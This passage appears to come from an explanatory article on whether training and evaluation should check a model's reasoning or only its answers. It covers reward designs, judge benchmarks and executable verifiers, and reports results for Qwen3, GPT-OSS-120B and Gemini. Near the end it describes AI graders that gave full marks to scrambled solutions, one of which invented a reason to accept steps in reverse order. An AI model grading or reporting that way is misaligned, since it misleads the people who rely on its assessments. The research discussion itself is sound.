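The safer conclusion from the first row is that training on answers doesn't teach a model to justify them or to explain why another answer fails. The row doesn't prove that the model's answers came from wrong reasoning, because the score includes questions about edited rules, which would have exposed many shortcuts. The model had also never practised writing falsifications, and it often got part of one right.

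For reinforcement learning, Zhang paired 270 sets of rules with four edited versions each, making 1,080 pairs. Only two of the four kinds of edit should change the outcome or the reasons for it. The model has to name the kind of edit and list what changed. Zhang compared three rewards on Qwen3-4B, averaging three runs of each.

| Reward | Change in the answer described correctly | Recognised whether the edit mattered |
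|---|---|---|
| Mainly for a completely correct record | 61.0% | 79.0% |
| For the change in the answer | 74.3% | 70.3% |
| Partial credit for each part | 74.7% | 78.1% |

Rewarding only answers taught the model to report changes too often, including after edits that had no effect. Partial credit prevented most of this, but all three versions still got every listed change right in only 43% to 44% of cases. In a separate test, partial credit didn't improve a smaller model's ability to name the edit in new kinds of rule sets.

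### When only the answer matters

Someone who needs the mean time at this one desk can use the 30-minute answer, whatever method produced it. A manager whose desks are all busy 80% of the time can likewise use the five-service-times rule. If a test's questions are like the ones a model will get in use, the model's accuracy on the test already reflects how often its shortcuts fail.

Checking the reasoning as well as the answer can make such a service worse. In the human comparison above, Gemini rejected 93 of the 555 correct answers whose reasoning the annotators had accepted, so a service that released only the answers Gemini approved would have withheld 17% of them.

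The method behind a correct answer matters when the inputs may move outside the tested range, as they do if the manager hires a faster clerk. It also matters when a student or an auditor relies on the working, and in training, because rewarding an answer makes the model more likely to use the same method again. *PRIME* suggests that checking reasoning during training can also improve the answers. Wang and colleagues rewarded a response only if its answer was right and GPT-OSS-120B judged the derivation sound. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 41.7% for Qwen3-8B-Base, up from 37.1% when only the answer was rewarded, and 47.1% for Qwen3-14B-Base, up from 43.2%. However, the larger model's score on one of the benchmarks, SuperGPQA, fell from 41.3% to 31.6%.

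### Judging written reasoning

Checking reasoning in ordinary prose usually takes a model judge, which brings back the problems that executable verifiers are meant to avoid. To build a hard test for such judges, Wang and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B assess each response eight times and kept those on which its verdicts differed. Eighteen subject experts then labelled the resulting 2,530 responses. On responses with a right answer but a wrong derivation, the accuracy of eight verifiers ranged from 4.7% to 45.9%.

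Four of those eight are specialised verifiers, which mainly compare final answers, so their low scores are expected. GPT-OSS-120B scored highest of the eight, even though the test contains only cases that were difficult for it. Stronger judges did better on the full test, where Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts' overall verdict on 88.6% of the responses, compared with 81.6% for GPT-OSS-120B.

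A correct answer can mislead a grader. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes graders that gave full marks to solutions with scrambled steps. One grader solved the problem again, got the same answer and didn't examine the order of the steps. Another noticed that the steps were in reverse order and made up a reason why this was acceptable.

Where a task allows it, an evaluator can instead ask for the reasoning in a form that a program can check, such as a formula for the queue, a rule about trains or a proof in Lean. The verifier can then test the formula or rule on inputs the model hasn't seen, or check each step of the proof. Neither check shows whether the model used that reasoning to find its answer.
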